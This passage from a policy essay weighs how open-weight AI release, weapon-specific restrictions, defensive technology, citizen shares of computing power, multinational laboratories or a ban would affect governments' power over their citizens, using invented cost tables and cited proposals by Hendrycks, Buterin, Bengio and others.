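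| Invented example | Government's cost factor | Opposition's cost factor | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has its own advanced AI, no publication | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Neither side has advanced AI, no publication | 2 | 2 | 32% |
| Either country after publication | 1 | 1.5 | 24% |

Publication helps the opposition a little if the government already has advanced AI, but it makes the government safer if that government could not have built or bought the AI itself. In the second case, even if the opposition's cost factor fell to 1, publication would lower the government's chance of falling from 32 percent to 25 percent. The results depend on the numbers used, but they show why open release could help citizens in China and harm citizens of a poorer dictatorship.

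The assumption that governments gain more is plausible because running AI takes computing power as well as a copy of the model. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and spread to ordinary people. AI systems are getting bigger and moving into larger datacenters. A movement that owns a thousand chips could have the same model as a government that owns a million, but the government could run a thousand times as many copies.

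That difference matters a great deal for surveillance. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, roughly one for every 60 people. AI could let a government assign an agent to every citizen. Giving each citizen their own agent would not cancel this out, because a citizen's agent can't stop a street camera from recording a face.

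In some tasks, extra computing power helps the government much less. A phone can encrypt a message that a whole datacenter can't decipher, if the encryption is sound and nobody has broken into the phone. Citizens can also use AI to check on officials. Page describes a Brazilian project from 2016 whose software, Rosie, searches legislators' expense claims for suspicious items and publishes the results. He also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which AI improved political knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did.

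None of these uses requires the most dangerous models. But open-weight models have an advantage for people living under a dictatorship. The government can block a foreign chatbot or demand a local company's records of what its users asked. A model running on a dissident's own computer needs no internet connection and leaves no records with a company. This is a good reason to publish fairly capable models, and it doesn't require publishing models that can help design a pathogen.

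### Can restrictions cover only the weapons?

Hendrycks and colleagues would withhold models able to help create weapons of mass destruction, but they don't oppose open-weight models in general. They accept that publishing weights has benefits, including for safety research. In their view, society should spread technologies that favor defenders and restrict those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

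They put biology in the second group because a virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. They also include attacks on power grids and water systems, because operators who can't shut the equipment down may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, and an attacker needs to find only one.

Restricting access to AI that can design pathogens would barely reduce citizens' power to resist a tyrant. A contagious disease is useless to a popular uprising because it would kill the people the uprising was supposed to free. But scientists need some of the same knowledge. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this difficulty in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He wants AI to help discover drugs, but asked whether models that could also help someone make "an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon"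 should be open source. Hendrycks and colleagues would give verified researchers access to such abilities and deny it to unknown customers.

Some evidence suggests that developers can leave a dangerous ability out of an open model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities but performed poorly on the dangerous material, even after further training on 300 million tokens of it. This result weakens Howard's claim that no general-purpose model can be safe to publish. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a question. A more capable model might also work out what its developers had left out.

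Hacking is harder to separate from legitimate uses. An AI system that finds flaws in phones can help a government install spyware, but it can also help a journalist find and remove it. A rule against all such systems would take them away from the journalist while the government's own hackers kept using them. Officials might also stretch the definition of a weapon to cover encryption or tools for organizing protests. A narrow restriction therefore needs a written list of forbidden abilities and a court or other independent body that can remove items from it.

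### Defenses for everyone

Buterin would spread technologies that protect people, an approach he called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. His examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, software mathematically proven to be secure, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. He argues that freedom does better where defense is easy, and cites mountainous Switzerland, which large empires found hard to conquer and rule.

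He is wary of military technology, even when democracies hold it. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he writes that supporting it means believing that the leading power "will reliably be one of the good guys". The objection strengthens his doubt, because a government that treats its allies well may still mistreat people at home.

Buterin reaches a different conclusion from Hendrycks and colleagues, but both would spread technology that favors defenders. They disagree about how quickly defenses can catch up. If air filters, vaccines and better software reduced the harm from private attack under open release from 60 to below 25, open release would become the better of the first two options in the table. But installing filters in most of the world's buildings would take many years, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon, so the defenses should come first.

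Defenses against terrorists and defenses against governments are often different. An air filter protects people from a virus no matter who releases it, and police can't use it to find dissidents, but it doesn't prevent mass arrests. Encryption protects dissidents but can also hide a terrorist plot. A government would naturally prefer to fund the filters, so companies, charities and volunteers may have to provide the protections citizens need against the state.

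### A share of computing power for every citizen

Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's AI chips, which addresses the weakness that open models leave. Citizens could lease out their share or go on strike by withholding it. The keys would distribute some of the power that AI creates, whereas welfare payments would distribute only the money.

The power this gives citizens depends on which chips the keys control. Suppose the keys cover half of a country's chips and one citizen in five joins a strike. The country would lose 10 percent of its computing power, which would hurt businesses and reduce tax revenue. But the police could keep their own systems running on the government's half. The keys would do more to restrain a government that depends on the wider economy than one that is ready to sacrifice it.

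People might also give up their shares. When Russia privatized its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of businessmen gained control of much of the economy. A poor citizen might likewise lease a key for decades for a little cash. Limiting each lease to a year would make this harder.

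The most serious problem is that a government could seize the datacenters or cancel the keys. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. In a 2025 essay on slowing AI in an emergency, Buterin suggested a way to make selective cancellation harder. Large AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Because the same signatures would work for every chip, the bodies could not switch off one group's share without stopping all the chips. He intended this as a way to pause AI worldwide, but it could also protect citizens' keys, as long as a government could not alter the chips or replace them with its own.

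### Several laboratories, or one?

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes a "multilateral, international network of research laboratories" to work on safe AI and on defenses against dangerous AI. His main concern is AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. But a network spread over several countries could also make it harder for one government to monopolize the strongest systems, provided that the laboratories did not answer only to their own governments.

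The best number of laboratories depends on the type of danger. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20 percent chance of being captured by people who would abuse it. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five are captured is 0.03 percent, so a monopoly is very unlikely. But the chance that at least one is captured is 67 percent. Having several laboratories is therefore much safer than having one if the danger is entrenchment, but more dangerous if a single leak is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bengio's network would need very strong security to reduce both risks.

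Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers a single project for the most advanced AI. His most ambitious proposal, described in the comments on Tabarrok's essay, is a "United Nations AGI Project" in which many countries could see the work and vote on each large training run. Foreign governments could then object if one country tried to take control. But they would have much less reason to object if a member used the resulting AI on its own people, and many might want to do the same.

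Domestic limits deal with that problem more directly. Since the limits might fail, the 55 in the table is too optimistic. If they have a 40 percent chance of holding, and failure returns the country to the first row, the expected total is 82. That is still better than 100, and on these assumptions even a small chance of success helps. The danger is that weak limits reassure people enough to let their government acquire capabilities they would otherwise have refused it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that the dispute over Anthropic's contract led to a debate mainly about which uses to forbid. It also raises the question of who decides what a phrase such as "any lawful use" allows. If the ministry that uses the AI decides, the country is effectively in the first row.

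### The case for a ban

A ban would protect citizens from capabilities that nobody could be trusted to hold. If nobody builds superintelligence, for example, no government can use it to stay in power permanently. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bengio was among the first to sign.

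Some supporters of a pause are worried about this danger. Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, wrote in the same discussion that advanced AI increases the risk of totalitarianism, and that he supports a pause partly to gain time to reduce that risk. But Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, thinks that regulation strict enough to satisfy the people most worried about AI would itself have a significant chance of producing totalitarianism.

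Ngo's fear depends on how governments would enforce the ban. Howard quotes the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who wrote that enforcing rules on every chip "would require surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". Howard thinks such policing would be unavoidable, because people could train a large model by connecting their gaming computers over the internet. Shavit considered it unacceptable and proposed monitoring the specialized chips in large datacenters instead. The growth of those datacenters supports Shavit's approach for now. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power, a ban would have to cover smaller and smaller machines and would come closer to Bostrom's surveillance system.

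Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. Without a way to verify compliance, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret. A secret project that succeeded could be worse than open competition, since the state that ran it might have no rival. If a failed ban leads to 150 units of harm, the ban needs at least a 50 percent chance of holding to do better than leaving the capabilities to a few states. To do better than domestic limits that have a 40 percent chance of success, the ban would need a 68 percent chance of holding.

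A real ban would also have to bind the governments that impose it. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay predicts that a pause would stop open research while governments and large companies carried on. Kokotajlo shares the concern about large companies and says that a pause has to cover the leading laboratories. At a minimum, he would require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build advanced AI in secret. The same duty would have to apply to government projects, which are the most likely to claim a national security exemption.
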